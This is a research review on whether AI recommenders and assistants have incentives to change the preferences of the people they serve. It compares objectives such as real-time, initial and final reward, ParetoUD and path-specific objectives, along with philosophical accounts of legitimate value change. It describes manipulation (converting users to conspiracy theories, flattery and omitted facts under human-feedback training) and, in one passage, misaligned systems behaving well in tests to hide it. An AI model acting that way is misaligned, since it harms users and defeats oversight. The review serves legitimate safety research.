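In another example, a person and a robot play the video game *Overcooked*, in which each dish needs three onions and one plate. The player enjoys whichever job they have been doing. If the player starts out caring only about plates, a robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to keep them away from the onions in case they start to like them. A robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to block access to the plates instead, because a player who loves onions can enjoy three deliveries per dish rather than one.

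Initial reward can even lead a system to change the preferences it is serving. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. In their version, Derek does not pursue this ambition on his own, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10. Judged by his initial preferences, the assistant should still make him a poet and keep him at it for as long as possible. This holds however miserable he is, because the objective does not count his misery.

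The case shows a limit of Everitt and colleagues' causal diagrams. An assistant that maximises Derek's initial reward gets no reward from the change in his preferences, so it has no instrumental control incentive on his later preferences. The change is a side effect of getting him to write poetry. The DR-MDP definition still counts this as an incentive for influence, since every optimal policy changes Derek. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition partly because Farquhar's group had found that side effects could be substantial on the simulated news site.

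A path-specific objective with a policy baseline gives the same result, because it scores the assistant by Derek's natural preferences. Without the assistant, he would have kept wanting to be a poet, so by that standard too the assistant should make him one.

### Three effects of the horizon

Researchers had disagreed about how far ahead a system should look. Krueger and colleagues favoured myopia as a way to avoid incentives for influence, but others found cases where a myopic system still had such incentives or a longer horizon removed them. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects.

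A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten conversations to change someone's politics, a system that trains on episodes of five conversations cannot learn to do it. A longer horizon also gives influence more time to increase the total reward, as it does with Bob. But it can also include losses that a shorter horizon leaves out. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline brings more reward now but leaves the reader disillusioned with all later recommendations. A recommender with a horizon of one step shows the headline. One with a longer horizon takes the later loss into account and chooses ordinary news, except perhaps at the last step it counts, since any loss after that is left out.

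All three effects can apply to the same kind of influence. In an example from the paper's appendix, the system commits at the start to either doing nothing or influencing the person. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence loses 10 at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. A horizon of one step is too short for the influence to happen.

| Horizon | Total from doing nothing | Total from influence |
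|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

The system has an incentive to influence preferences only at horizons from 6 to 15. An engineer who checked only horizons 5 and 20 would find no incentive and could wrongly conclude that 10 was safe. In a more contrived example, the incentive exists at every odd horizon and no others.

A real system could influence people in several ways at once, and each may be dangerous over a different range of horizons. Lengthening a recommender's horizon to get rid of clickbait might let it find a strategy for making users addicted, while shortening the horizon again could bring back the clickbait. Whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies was an open empirical question when the paper appeared.

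A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicting how much longer the user will watch in that session. Its prediction depends on the videos it will show next, although it looks myopic because it chooses only one at a time. Each time engineers retrain the predictor on data from the latest version, they perform a round of policy improvement, a standard procedure in reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the policy that maximises watching time over the whole session. They add that real platforms keep changing, predict imperfectly, and often filter or reorder their recommendations, all of which may weaken the effect. Krueger and colleagues had found a similar problem with population-based training.

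### Eight objectives

Since no horizon is safe in general, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. They devised two of these, and the other six correspond at least roughly to earlier methods or proposals.

| Objective | What it maximises | Existing practice that resembles it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's reward by the person's θ at that step | Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement | Converts Bob at any horizon above 2 |
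| Final reward | Every step's reward by the θ the person ends up with | RLHF for chatbots, counting each token as a step | Converts Bob even at horizon 1 |
| Initial reward | Every step's reward by the person's first θ | Training a chatbot for long conversations on a reward model learned beforehand | Locks preferences in, or makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step's reward by the θ the person would have had without the system | The 2022 penalty and path-specific objectives | Cannot aim to improve on the natural course, and still makes Derek a poet |
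| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the natural course of θ unchanged | None (new in the paper) | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The present step's reward by the present θ | Most recommenders in use when the paper appeared, and RLHF, counting each reply as a step | Chooses clickbait, and gives up planning ahead |
| Privileged reward | Every step's reward by one chosen θ* | Methods that try to correct people's feedback for bias | Someone has to choose θ*, and serving it can lead people away from it |
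| ParetoUD | Finds an efficient policy that no reachable θ ranks below inaction | None (new in the paper) | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward is a sensible objective in that people are often better judges of an experience once they can look back on it. But it ignores everything they thought beforehand. With a horizon of one step, it favors showing Bob conspiracy theories, because this turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores it at 100, while the natural Bob scores doing nothing at 10.

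The constrained objective is stricter than the natural shifts objective. It forbids any policy that changes the course of the person's θ, so it protects Derek. But in most of the paper's examples it allows only inaction, and it would also rule out any effective tutor or therapist.

Privileged reward works well if the designer picks a good θ*. One candidate is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The proposal describes a standard but gives no way to find out what it requires. Even if designers could find out, side effects would remain a problem, as Derek's case shows if his ambition is the chosen standard.

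### Human feedback as final reward

The table lists reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) under two objectives, because its classification depends on what counts as a step.

Carroll and colleagues first treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as one step. They assume that raters begin every answer in the same state of mind and that each token may change it slightly. Raters usually read the whole answer before judging it, so their ratings reflect their state of mind at the end. Training on these ratings therefore resembles maximising final reward. An answer can score well by meeting the rater's original standards or by changing how the rater judges it, for example through flattery or by omitting inconvenient facts. Carroll and colleagues admit that calling this a preference change somewhat stretches the idea.

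If a step is instead one complete reply, the same training is myopic, because standard RLHF scores each reply separately and ignores its effect on later turns. It does not reward a chatbot for making someone easier to influence ten replies later, but it can still reward flattery in the current reply.

Small changes in how companies collect feedback could produce other objectives. If users rated every reply and engineers maximised the total over a conversation, the objective would resemble real-time reward. If users gave one rating at the end, the objective would resemble final reward over the whole conversation, and the chatbot would have many turns to influence that rating.

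These comparisons make the simplifying assumptions that the system can tell a person's cognitive state from the information it has, that different people in the same state change in the same way, and that the training covers enough people and situations. In practice, a reward model blends the judgements of many people in many states of mind. Carroll and colleagues think this blend acts like a privileged reward function that nobody chose on purpose, and they see little reason to expect it to strike the right balance. In ordinary RLHF, the incentive is to influence the raters, who may not be the people who later use the chatbot.

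### Influence that every self accepts

Of the eight objectives, ParetoUD comes closest to allowing good influence while ruling out the bad. It is based on a condition the paper calls unambiguous desirability. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when θ judges every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

In other words, no version of the person would rather the system had done nothing. The condition comes from game theory, where a deal is individually rational if no party would do better by staying out. ParetoUD also requires the policy to be efficient, meaning that no other acceptable policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

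This works for Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career the system encouraged, but the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the system encourage either career, without choosing between them or needing to compare the strength of one self's preference with another's.

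With Bob, the condition allows only inaction. The natural Bob scores showing him conspiracy theories 110 points below doing nothing each time, so any policy that ever shows them fails by his standard. This is the right result for Bob, but a single dissenting self can also block helpful actions in the same way.

The condition also requires an action to be acceptable under every cognitive state the system could bring about, even if it never does. If a news assistant could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist but never does, it could still recommend a reliable newspaper only if Bob would approve as a conspiracy theorist. A system with more ways to change people can reach more such states, and any one of them can rule out an action. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good action available, its designers should reconsider whether to build it.

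The paper describes a trade-off. Designers can build systems that act only where the benefit is unambiguous, and so often do nothing, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. The paper is still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change.

### The same numbers with a different answer

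Carroll and colleagues show that eight objectives fail, but they do not prove that every possible objective does. They also considered minimising the largest regret that any self might feel, along with some standard rules for combining the preferences of different people, and expected no better results.

Their broadest argument compares Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once a nudge has made her energetic, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100. The scores and transitions are exactly the same as Bob's.

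Suppose the system ought to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. No general objective can produce both results from the DR-MDP alone, because the model omits whatever distinguishes conspiracy theories from exercise, which makes the two cases mathematically identical.

One could answer that the model should include more information, such as that Bob's conversion relies on falsehoods or that Diana decided last week to get fit. Carroll and colleagues agree that their argument partly depends on an incomplete description, but they doubt that anyone could gather all the morally relevant information in practice, especially in the form of rewards. The argument also requires us to be confident about both cases, yet they consider the nudges to Diana hard to assess, because a trainer that ignores her wish to be left alone may be paternalistic.

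### What full knowledge would leave unsolved

The model has other gaps. It requires a definition of doing nothing, even when the system is a feed. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues use showing ordinary news as that definition, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Most of their analysis also leaves out cognitive states that nobody can reach, such as being perfectly informed, even though people may aspire to them.

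The DR-MDP also cannot directly express a meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change. Its reward functions score actions and their results in the world, not a change from one θ to another. Bob's reward function can penalize showing him conspiracy theories, but it cannot separately penalize his coming to like them.

The examples are tiny, most with only one or two states of the world. One counterexample is enough to show that an objective can fail, but these examples don't show how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues also assume that developers care only about the user's welfare. They expect commercial pressure to make matters worse.

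The largest assumption is that the designer knows every reachable reward function and how each action would change the person. In practice, a company would have to learn both from data. The paper sketches a method that groups people by cognitive state, learns a reward function for each group, and uses records of behaviour to estimate how people move between states. The method's closest precedent is the 2022 work done in simulation.

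Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption makes their conclusion stronger. Bob's designer knows how both versions of him would score every action and exactly what would turn one into the other, but still has to decide which version to serve. Better data might fix an objective that failed only because the system misunderstood people, but it would not settle this decision. Uncertainty about Bob's preferences would be an additional problem.

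This holds for the preferences people express at different times. Someone who believes that Bob has a single true set of preferences behind his changing judgements could object that the designer lacks full knowledge, and that learning the true set would settle the matter. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a set exists, and argue that nobody could learn it anyway. One way would be to model every way in which people's feedback departs from what they truly want, but Carroll and colleagues think no known method can do this. The other would be to collect feedback from people under ideal conditions, but the philosopher Roderick Firth thought an ideal judge would have to be omniscient.

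## Whether the models assume away the hardest part

A negative result, like the one about Bob in the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, is stronger if it holds even under generous assumptions, but a remedy that needs such assumptions is weaker. If a method prevents manipulation only when its designer already understands how people's preferences work, a critic can fairly say that it assumes away the hard part. So we have to ask what each remedy assumes, and whether anyone has since managed without that assumption.

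### Preferences that the assistant cannot change

Assistance games have relied on fixed preferences since 2016 because the assumption makes them easier to solve. Games in which each player knows things the other does not are extremely hard to solve in general. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined, the human's only private information is their preferences, θ, which they know from the start. The researchers proved that a single planner choosing for both players can then find the best joint strategy by solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the planner cannot see the full state. With 100 states of the world and 20 possible values of θ, the problem has only 2,000 hidden states. The robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ, not the full history.

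The simplified problem was still hard because, at every step, the planner had to choose what the human would do under each possible θ. With five actions and ten values of θ, there were almost ten million combinations. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this growth with a method that also works without assuming the human acts rationally, but it keeps θ fixed.

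Laidlaw and colleagues then scaled assistance games from fewer than 20 possible goals to more than 10⁴⁰⁰, the number of possible building plans in their version of Minecraft. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm barely helped the player. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points, so it learned to place very few. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the plan from acting on it. A neural network predicts the plan and the player's next move, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to look ahead.

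The assistant also needed a realistic simulated player to train with, and assuming that players are rational did not produce one. Simulated players trained only to maximise reward finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. The researchers therefore recorded five people playing 18 games and trained simulated players to imitate them, with some planning added. The version they chose finished 44% in the same time.

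An assistant trained with this simulated player also helped real people, who needed significantly fewer actions to build a house than they did alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. The researchers knew that preferences can change. Russell and Dragan co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 paper on changing preferences, and Carroll played the human expert.

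The recorded players saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint, so their goal was unlikely to change. The assistant earns points by reducing the number of blocks that differ from the plan. If players could change their minds and the score followed their current plan, the assistant could earn points without placing a block, by talking the player out of wanting a roof. Fixing the player's goal, θ, rules this out by definition, so the game cannot show how to prevent it.

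Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots, with θ as a written description of a task and a second language model judging whether the conversation had accomplished it. The chatbot would gain little by fooling the user, because the second model would judge by the description. But if the user came to want something else halfway through, the chatbot would still be working on the task as first described. This is the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues found in systems that serve a person's initial preferences.

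In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues partly relaxed the assumption in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* by letting θ differ from one round to the next. They measured success by regret, the gap between what the human and assistant earn and what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned with the same preferences. Their learning methods approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that best total. They proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

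However, the sequence of preferences has to be set before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can alter it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show what goes wrong if "nature", the imaginary player that picks the preferences, can respond to the game. Suppose there are three preferences, the human can send only two signals, and the human and assistant score a point whenever the assistant identifies the preference. The best strategy in hindsight identifies the two most common preferences, so it is right at least two thirds of the time. But nature can always pick a preference that the assistant has at most a 50% chance of identifying. Over 600 rounds, the human and assistant can expect to score at least 100 points fewer than the best strategy in hindsight, however they learn.

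Nature is an adversary in this model, whereas an assistant that could influence people would gain by making their preferences easier to satisfy. Regret would not measure this influence. If the assistant narrowed someone's three preferences to one, it could be right every time from then on, and its regret in those rounds would be zero because the best strategy in hindsight would do no better with that one preference. The extensions that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suggest do not include preferences that the assistant can change.

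*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) relaxes other assumptions. It describes variants in which users have limited rationality, and others in which the assistant's actions interfere with what it learns about the human. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still draws θ, the human's preference parameter, once, at the start of the game. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) allows users' preferences to change as they interact with an assistant that adapts to their feedback. But an assistant can adapt to a change in preferences without anyone knowing whether the assistant caused it.

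The critics are right that these assistance games still leave out preference manipulation, ten years after the first paper. The DR-MDP includes it, but Carroll and colleagues used that model to show how objectives fail and did not build an assistant that avoids the failures.

### Knowing what to protect

Path-specific objectives do account for a system that can change people, but designers have to decide which parts of a person are delicate, meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Farquhar and colleagues list this among the remaining challenges and call it a complicated ethical decision. They add that it is unclear how to divide the real world into variables, and that beliefs are hard to observe.

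If designers wrongly leave something unprotected, the system can have an incentive to change it. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately left readers' loyalty unprotected on the simulated news site. If part of that loyalty were really compulsive use, the recommender would still have an incentive to increase it.

Designers could respond by protecting more variables. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post applied this approach to the post's example of a mobile game, where the system chooses opponents in order to sell equipment. Designers could protect players' opinions of weapons, then their knowledge of the game, and so on. Each addition would make the system worse at increasing sales, until choosing opponents at random would be simpler.

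Designers also have to estimate how the protected variables would have developed by default. Experiments alone are not enough for this over more than one step. For example, a video might make a user stay longer on a site. The longer stay brings more clicks, which the objective should count, but also changes the user's tastes, an effect the objective should ignore. To measure the right quantity directly, an experimenter would need the same user both to stay, so the clicks could be counted, and to leave, so their tastes could be observed without the effect of the longer stay.

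A simulator can run both histories and combine them, but a simulator of how a person's tastes develop is much of what the critics say is missing. Farquhar and colleagues cite Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method for predicting preferences as promising progress, though someone still has to supply the rule that connects preferences to clicks.

Errors in the simulator may matter less than expected. If the estimate of preferences does not depend on the system's action, a bad estimate makes the system serve the wrong preferences but does not restore the incentive to manipulate them. This argument requires the model to separate the protected variable correctly from everything else, and Armstrong and Gorman's example of the mace shows how a model learned from data can fail to do so.

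Measuring preferences can also change them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, although the odds were identical. A designer who asks users what they want, in order to protect those preferences, may therefore already be influencing them.

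### Influence that nobody aimed for

Even a correct choice of variables protects people only if they are unlikely to be harmed by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with a website that makes people type a project's name before deleting it, which prevents accidents but does not stop deliberate damage. Path-specific objectives are best suited to things that are similarly hard to harm by accident but easy to harm on purpose.

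It is uncertain whether people's preferences are stable in this sense. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user who would be radicalised by the content that most interests them. A recommender that only tried to interest this user would radicalise them without having any incentive to do so. Harmless cases, however many, cannot prove that a state is stable, because a single case like this one would prove that it isn't. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is a matter of degree and that only evidence can establish it.

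Another example from the comments on Armstrong and Gorman's post shows what removing the incentive can and cannot do. A site suggests five posts, one at a time, and the user leaves as soon as they decline one. They click on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but after reading it they click on every later panda post.

| Posts suggested | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if opinions never changed |
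|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A recommender that maximises real clicks shows pandas and changes the user's opinion of them, while one that maximises the clicks in the last column shows cats. But if every post on the site changed the user's opinions, the recommender would change them whichever objective it had.

Designers can avoid relying on stability by also forbidding side effects, as Carroll and colleagues did in their constrained objective, but the system may then often have to do nothing.

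### A system that does nothing

Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence is meaningless without a policy that counts as doing nothing, and ParetoUD needs such a policy to decide which actions are acceptable. Path-specific objectives similarly need a default action.

Kanwal and Tran argue that systems that structure people's interactions are never neutral, because any design makes some actions easier and others harder. Researchers still assume a neutral form of inaction, which they have approximated with, for example, a random feed. Carroll and colleagues recommend extra caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

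This is a serious problem for measuring influence. It is less serious for the argument about Bob, because his two selves rank the system's options in opposite orders whether or not one of them is called "doing nothing".

### Systems that pursue what their training rewards

All the arguments from incentives assume that a system will act on its incentives. Carey and colleagues write that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly, and that it does so by assuming an agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. In their work, and in the later paper by Everitt and colleagues, an incentive exists only if it holds for every optimal policy. This lets them analyse a system without knowing how it works inside, as long as it chooses optimally, which a trained network may not do.

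*The Reasons that Agents Act* includes a definition of intention, from earlier work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, that can be applied to any policy. Roughly, a system intends to influence something if another policy would serve it just as well, provided that the system's current effect on that thing were guaranteed to happen anyway.

The recommender shows two type B videos, for 1.1 expected clicks, because the first raises the chance of a click on the second from 0.3 to 0.8. If that change in taste were guaranteed whichever video came first, showing A and then B would bring 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 expected clicks, and the recommender would have no reason to show B first. By this definition, it therefore intends to change the user's taste. The same test would work on a mediocre policy.

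A more worrying possibility is that the network pursues something other than its training objective. The definition of intention does not help here, because applying it requires knowing what the system values. A proof that an objective creates no incentive for influence does not help either. The theorem about MONA by Farquhar and colleagues, for instance, describes an agent that maximises the reward its engineers specified, and Soares fears that a highly capable system would not do this.

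Testing might not reveal whether an AI system is misaligned. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* argues that misaligned systems that wanted to affect the real world would strategically behave well in tests. It explores whether the people in charge could keep a system from knowing if a task is real, because that uncertainty might sometimes lead a misaligned system to reveal itself.

Experiments with trained networks avoid part of the problem, since researchers can observe what the networks do. Krueger and colleagues did not have to assume that their recommenders would act on an incentive. But the networks were small, and the team tested them on simulated users whose rules it had written.

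### What the simple cases prove

| Model | Can the system change preferences? | What designers have to supply | Baseline | Tests of trained systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | No | A model of how people play | None needed | Real players |
| Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | No, though preferences can vary | A sequence of preferences set before play | None needed | None, but proofs about particular learning methods |
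| Carroll and colleagues (2022) | Yes | A rule connecting preferences to clicks | Initial preferences and a random recommender | Simulated users |
| Everitt and colleagues | Yes | A causal diagram and a model of users' original opinions | Original opinions | None |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Yes | A list of delicate variables and an estimate of their default course | A trusted policy, a rule of thumb or the current state | Simulated users |
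| Carroll and colleagues (2024) | Yes | Every reachable set of preferences and how actions lead to it | Inaction | None |

Carroll and colleagues defend their tiny examples as proofs that failures exist. Anyone who proposes serving people's initial preferences as a general solution still has to say what should happen to Derek, the unhappy poet, even if his case is artificial.

Defenders can also point out that theory usually advances by relaxing one assumption at a time. Malik and colleagues dropped the assumption that humans are rational, and Farquhar's group extended a method for single decisions to many steps. Carroll and colleagues replaced fully specified user models with partly learned ones in 2022, and in 2024 they extended the standard MDP so that a person's reward function could change. These researchers mostly stated their assumptions, which let others see what to work on next.

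A critic can reply that this progress has been on the easier assumptions. Critics think the danger is that a highly capable system might not pursue the objective it was trained on, and better models of users will not show whether it does. This question cannot be settled with the theorems, because the system's objective is one of their assumptions.

But if engineers solved the critics' problem and could make a system pursue exactly what they specified, they would still have to choose what to specify, and all eight objectives in the 2024 paper have serious flaws. Soares thinks choosing a target is the easier task. Even if he is right, the 2024 paper did not assume that task away. The charge of assuming away the hardest part fits assistance games much better, and it partly fits path-specific objectives, which leave designers to decide what to protect and to estimate how it would have developed.

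### A test on real people

The most useful next result would be a remedy that works with a model of users learned from real people. In the AssistanceZero work, researchers learned a model of how people play from a few recorded games, trained an assistant on that model, and then tested the assistant with real players, but those players had fixed goals. For changing preferences, researchers could learn from a platform's records how tastes develop under different feeds, then train one recommender with a remedy and one without. They could randomly assign consenting users to either recommender or a baseline feed, and measure their preferences by something other than clicks.

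The remedy would pass if it reduced unwanted changes by about as much as the model predicted and the recommender was still worth using. If it worked only on the simulated users, the critics could reasonably say it depended on knowing how people change. Even with simulated users, the learned model in the 2022 experiments badly overestimated one recommender's score.

Repeating the trial with increasingly capable recommenders would show whether the remedy weakens as they improve. This matters because Krueger and colleagues found signs that only fairly strong learners pick up the incentive to change their users. Even if the remedy worked in every trial, it could still fail in a system more capable than any tested, or in one that behaved differently because it recognised the trial.

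## Whether anyone can say which influence is legitimate

In the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories and Diana's nudge toward being more active are mathematically identical. People's meta-preferences, meaning what they think about their own preferences, might be one way to distinguish the two cases.

### Asking people which changes they want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, objected to the remedies proposed by Everitt's, Carroll's and Farquhar's groups because none of them accounts for whether users are glad to have changed. Suppose two people come to love long documentaries after months on the same site. One had hoped to develop that taste, and the other resents the lost evenings. The causal diagram is the same for both. Ashton and Franklin conclude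 that only a user's meta-preferences can separate a welcome change from an unwelcome one.

They sort attitudes to a taste into four kinds.

| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having this attitude | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Dislikes having this attitude | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

If Diana hates exercise and wishes she didn't, she belongs in the bottom right-hand corner, and she may be grateful for the nudge.

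Ashton and Franklin also consider what people want their future preferences to be, since a person can enjoy a guilty pleasure without wanting to lose it. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them because so many dishes contain them. A recommender could do harm by changing people's tastes against their wishes, or by preventing them from changing a taste they wanted to change. Penalizing a recommender for departing from natural preference shifts would discourage it from helping someone learn to like mushrooms.

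People also care how their preferences are changed. The mushroom hater might sign up for a cookery course but object to a feed that slipped mushrooms into every recipe. Ashton and Franklin call it manipulation when an outsider deliberately changes a person's preferences without permission, even if the person knows how the influence works. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues instead used a definition based on covertness.

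A recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users the tastes it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them say if these are wrong.

Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could respond by changing the user's meta-preferences. Suppose a change in taste would bring 100 extra clicks and the user has a 10% chance of agreeing to it. Asking straight away would gain 10 clicks on average. If showing a week of articles in praise of trying new things loses 20 clicks but raises the chance of agreement to 90%, showing them before asking would gain 70 on average. A recommender rewarded for clicks would then have an instrumental control incentive on the user's meta-preferences.

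Designers could protect meta-preferences with a path-specific objective. This would work best if meta-preferences are hard to change by accident, and Ashton and Franklin think they are fairly stable. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But a chronic illness can change even that wish, and nobody knew how easily a recommender could. People can also have preferences about their meta-preferences, and so on indefinitely. Wherever designers stop, they still need a reason to accept some changes at that level and reject others.

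### Before, during or after

Philosophers struggled with changing desires long before recommender systems existed. Parfit (1984) imagines that someone injects you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which you always have available. The drug is neither pleasant nor painful, but you would rather not be addicted, both before the first injection and at all times after it.

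If your life goes better the more your desires are fulfilled, and stronger desires count for more, then the injection benefits you. For example, satisfying a craving that counts for 10 each morning would outweigh a regret that counts for 2, though these numbers are invented. Parfit finds this conclusion implausible. Real-time reward favours converting Bob for much the same reason.

Parfit shows that it also fails to ignore any desire a person would prefer not to have, as a recommender might do with guilty pleasures. People in great pain strongly want to be out of it, and they would prefer not to have that desire, because without it they would not be in pain. A theory that ignored the desire would imply that great pain was not bad for them. Parfit thinks it more plausible to count only preferences about one's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. This gives the right answer about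 the drug, since you never want to be addicted. It does not help with Bob if his view of his whole life changes along with his beliefs.

Parfit asks whether past and future desires should count as much as present ones. He imagines that for fifty years he wants to help save Venice, even if he later stops caring about it, and that he then does stop caring. If all his desires count equally, he may have to keep paying into the Venice fund for the rest of his life. In an example he takes from Thomas Nagel, a young man who values risk and spontaneity knows that in twenty years he will value wealth and security instead. If his future desires count equally, he could have to avoid signing a petition that would embarrass him in middle age. Parfit answers that where values are at stake, people should act on the values they now believe to be justified.

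That answer is sensible for someone deciding what to do today, but an assistant that serves the same man for twenty years cannot simply adopt it, because which moment counts as "now" keeps changing. Its designers would still have to choose between initial and real-time reward.

Relying on people's approval afterwards has a similar weakness, which is familiar from debates about nudges. These are small changes in presentation that steer people's choices without forbidding anything. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, finds that asking whether people think themselves better off is an ambiguous test when the nudge itself produces the preferences they judge by. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, looks for an alternative for cases where people approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*,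 add that people might be happy with either choice in a life-changing decision.

Asking beforehand has a different problem. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that nobody can rationally decide whether to have a first child by imagining what it would be like. The experience is unlike any other, so a childless person cannot know how good or bad it will be. Parents cannot convey it by describing it, just as a description cannot convey the taste of Vegemite to someone who has never tasted anything similar. Becoming a parent may also replace a person's core preferences. Cautious rules, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, do not help, because they also require some idea of how bad each outcome would be.

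In *Transformative Choices*, Chang disputes that such transformations raise any difficulty for standard approaches to rational choice. Even if Paul is right, few recommendations change a person the way having a child does, and people can judge well enough whether they want to acquire a taste for mushrooms. But consent would be least useful for judging the largest changes, such as a religious conversion or a deep attachment to an AI companion.

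### How the change came about

In *The Value Change Problem*, Ammann (2023) judges a change in someone's values by how it happened, regardless of whether their earlier or later self approves of the result. Daniel, for example, is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz after joining a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate because Daniel was more able to direct the process and to slow, stop or change it.

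A third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender shows them many videos about it. Finley did not set out to like jazz, and the recommender may have made it harder to stop, but it did not coerce them as the cult coerced Elsa. Ammann finds the case ambiguous, which is a problem because it is the one that resembles real platforms.

Ammann's account shows that the DR-MDP is missing the person's own actions. The person changes in response to what the system does, so the model does not show whether Bob went looking for conspiracy theories or could have turned them off. Researchers could add the person's actions, as assistance games do, and estimate how often someone who wants to stop a change succeeds. But influence can remove the wish to stop, so after a year in the cult, Elsa might be free to leave but no longer want to.

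The test may also forbid good changes. One commenter compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann accepts that the test would usually rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, but considers it riskier to do without the test. The account is provisional, and Ammann wants to try it on parenting and education, where adults shape children's values before the children can direct much for themselves.

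Ammann wants AI systems to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* made the same argument in 2023 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

### What better information would leave open

Some changes of preference are easy to deal with. If a man wants a glass of wine and doesn't know it is poisoned, an assistant should go by what he would want if he knew. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Ashton and Franklin wrote with Carroll and Tan Zhi-Xuan, accepts this approach as a partial solution. The approach can cover people who learn new facts, discover what they enjoy, or think harder about what they value.

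The paper argues that asking what a person would want with more information does not cover genuine value change. People's values may drift, or people may deliberately take up a new way of life or adapt to an addictive or oppressive environment. Their later preferences are then no better informed than their earlier ones, so the test gives no reason to favor either. Adding up the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves requires somebody to set the weights. The paper also objects that adding them up treats a person as a series of moments and ignores what unites those moments.

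A commenter on Ammann's posts denied that genuine value change happens. In this view, people never want their deepest values to change, and any values that do change were only means of serving the deepest ones. If so, enough information would in principle settle whether any given influence was legitimate, but designers would still need a way to tell which of Bob's values were the deepest.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that the people affected by an AI assistant negotiate the standards for a good one, and that the assistant meet those standards instead of satisfying preferences. A good assistant would admit when it was unsure what someone valued, and would help with a hard choice without pretending to know the best option. It would also let the person's values change in "normatively acceptable" ways, without manipulating or restricting them.

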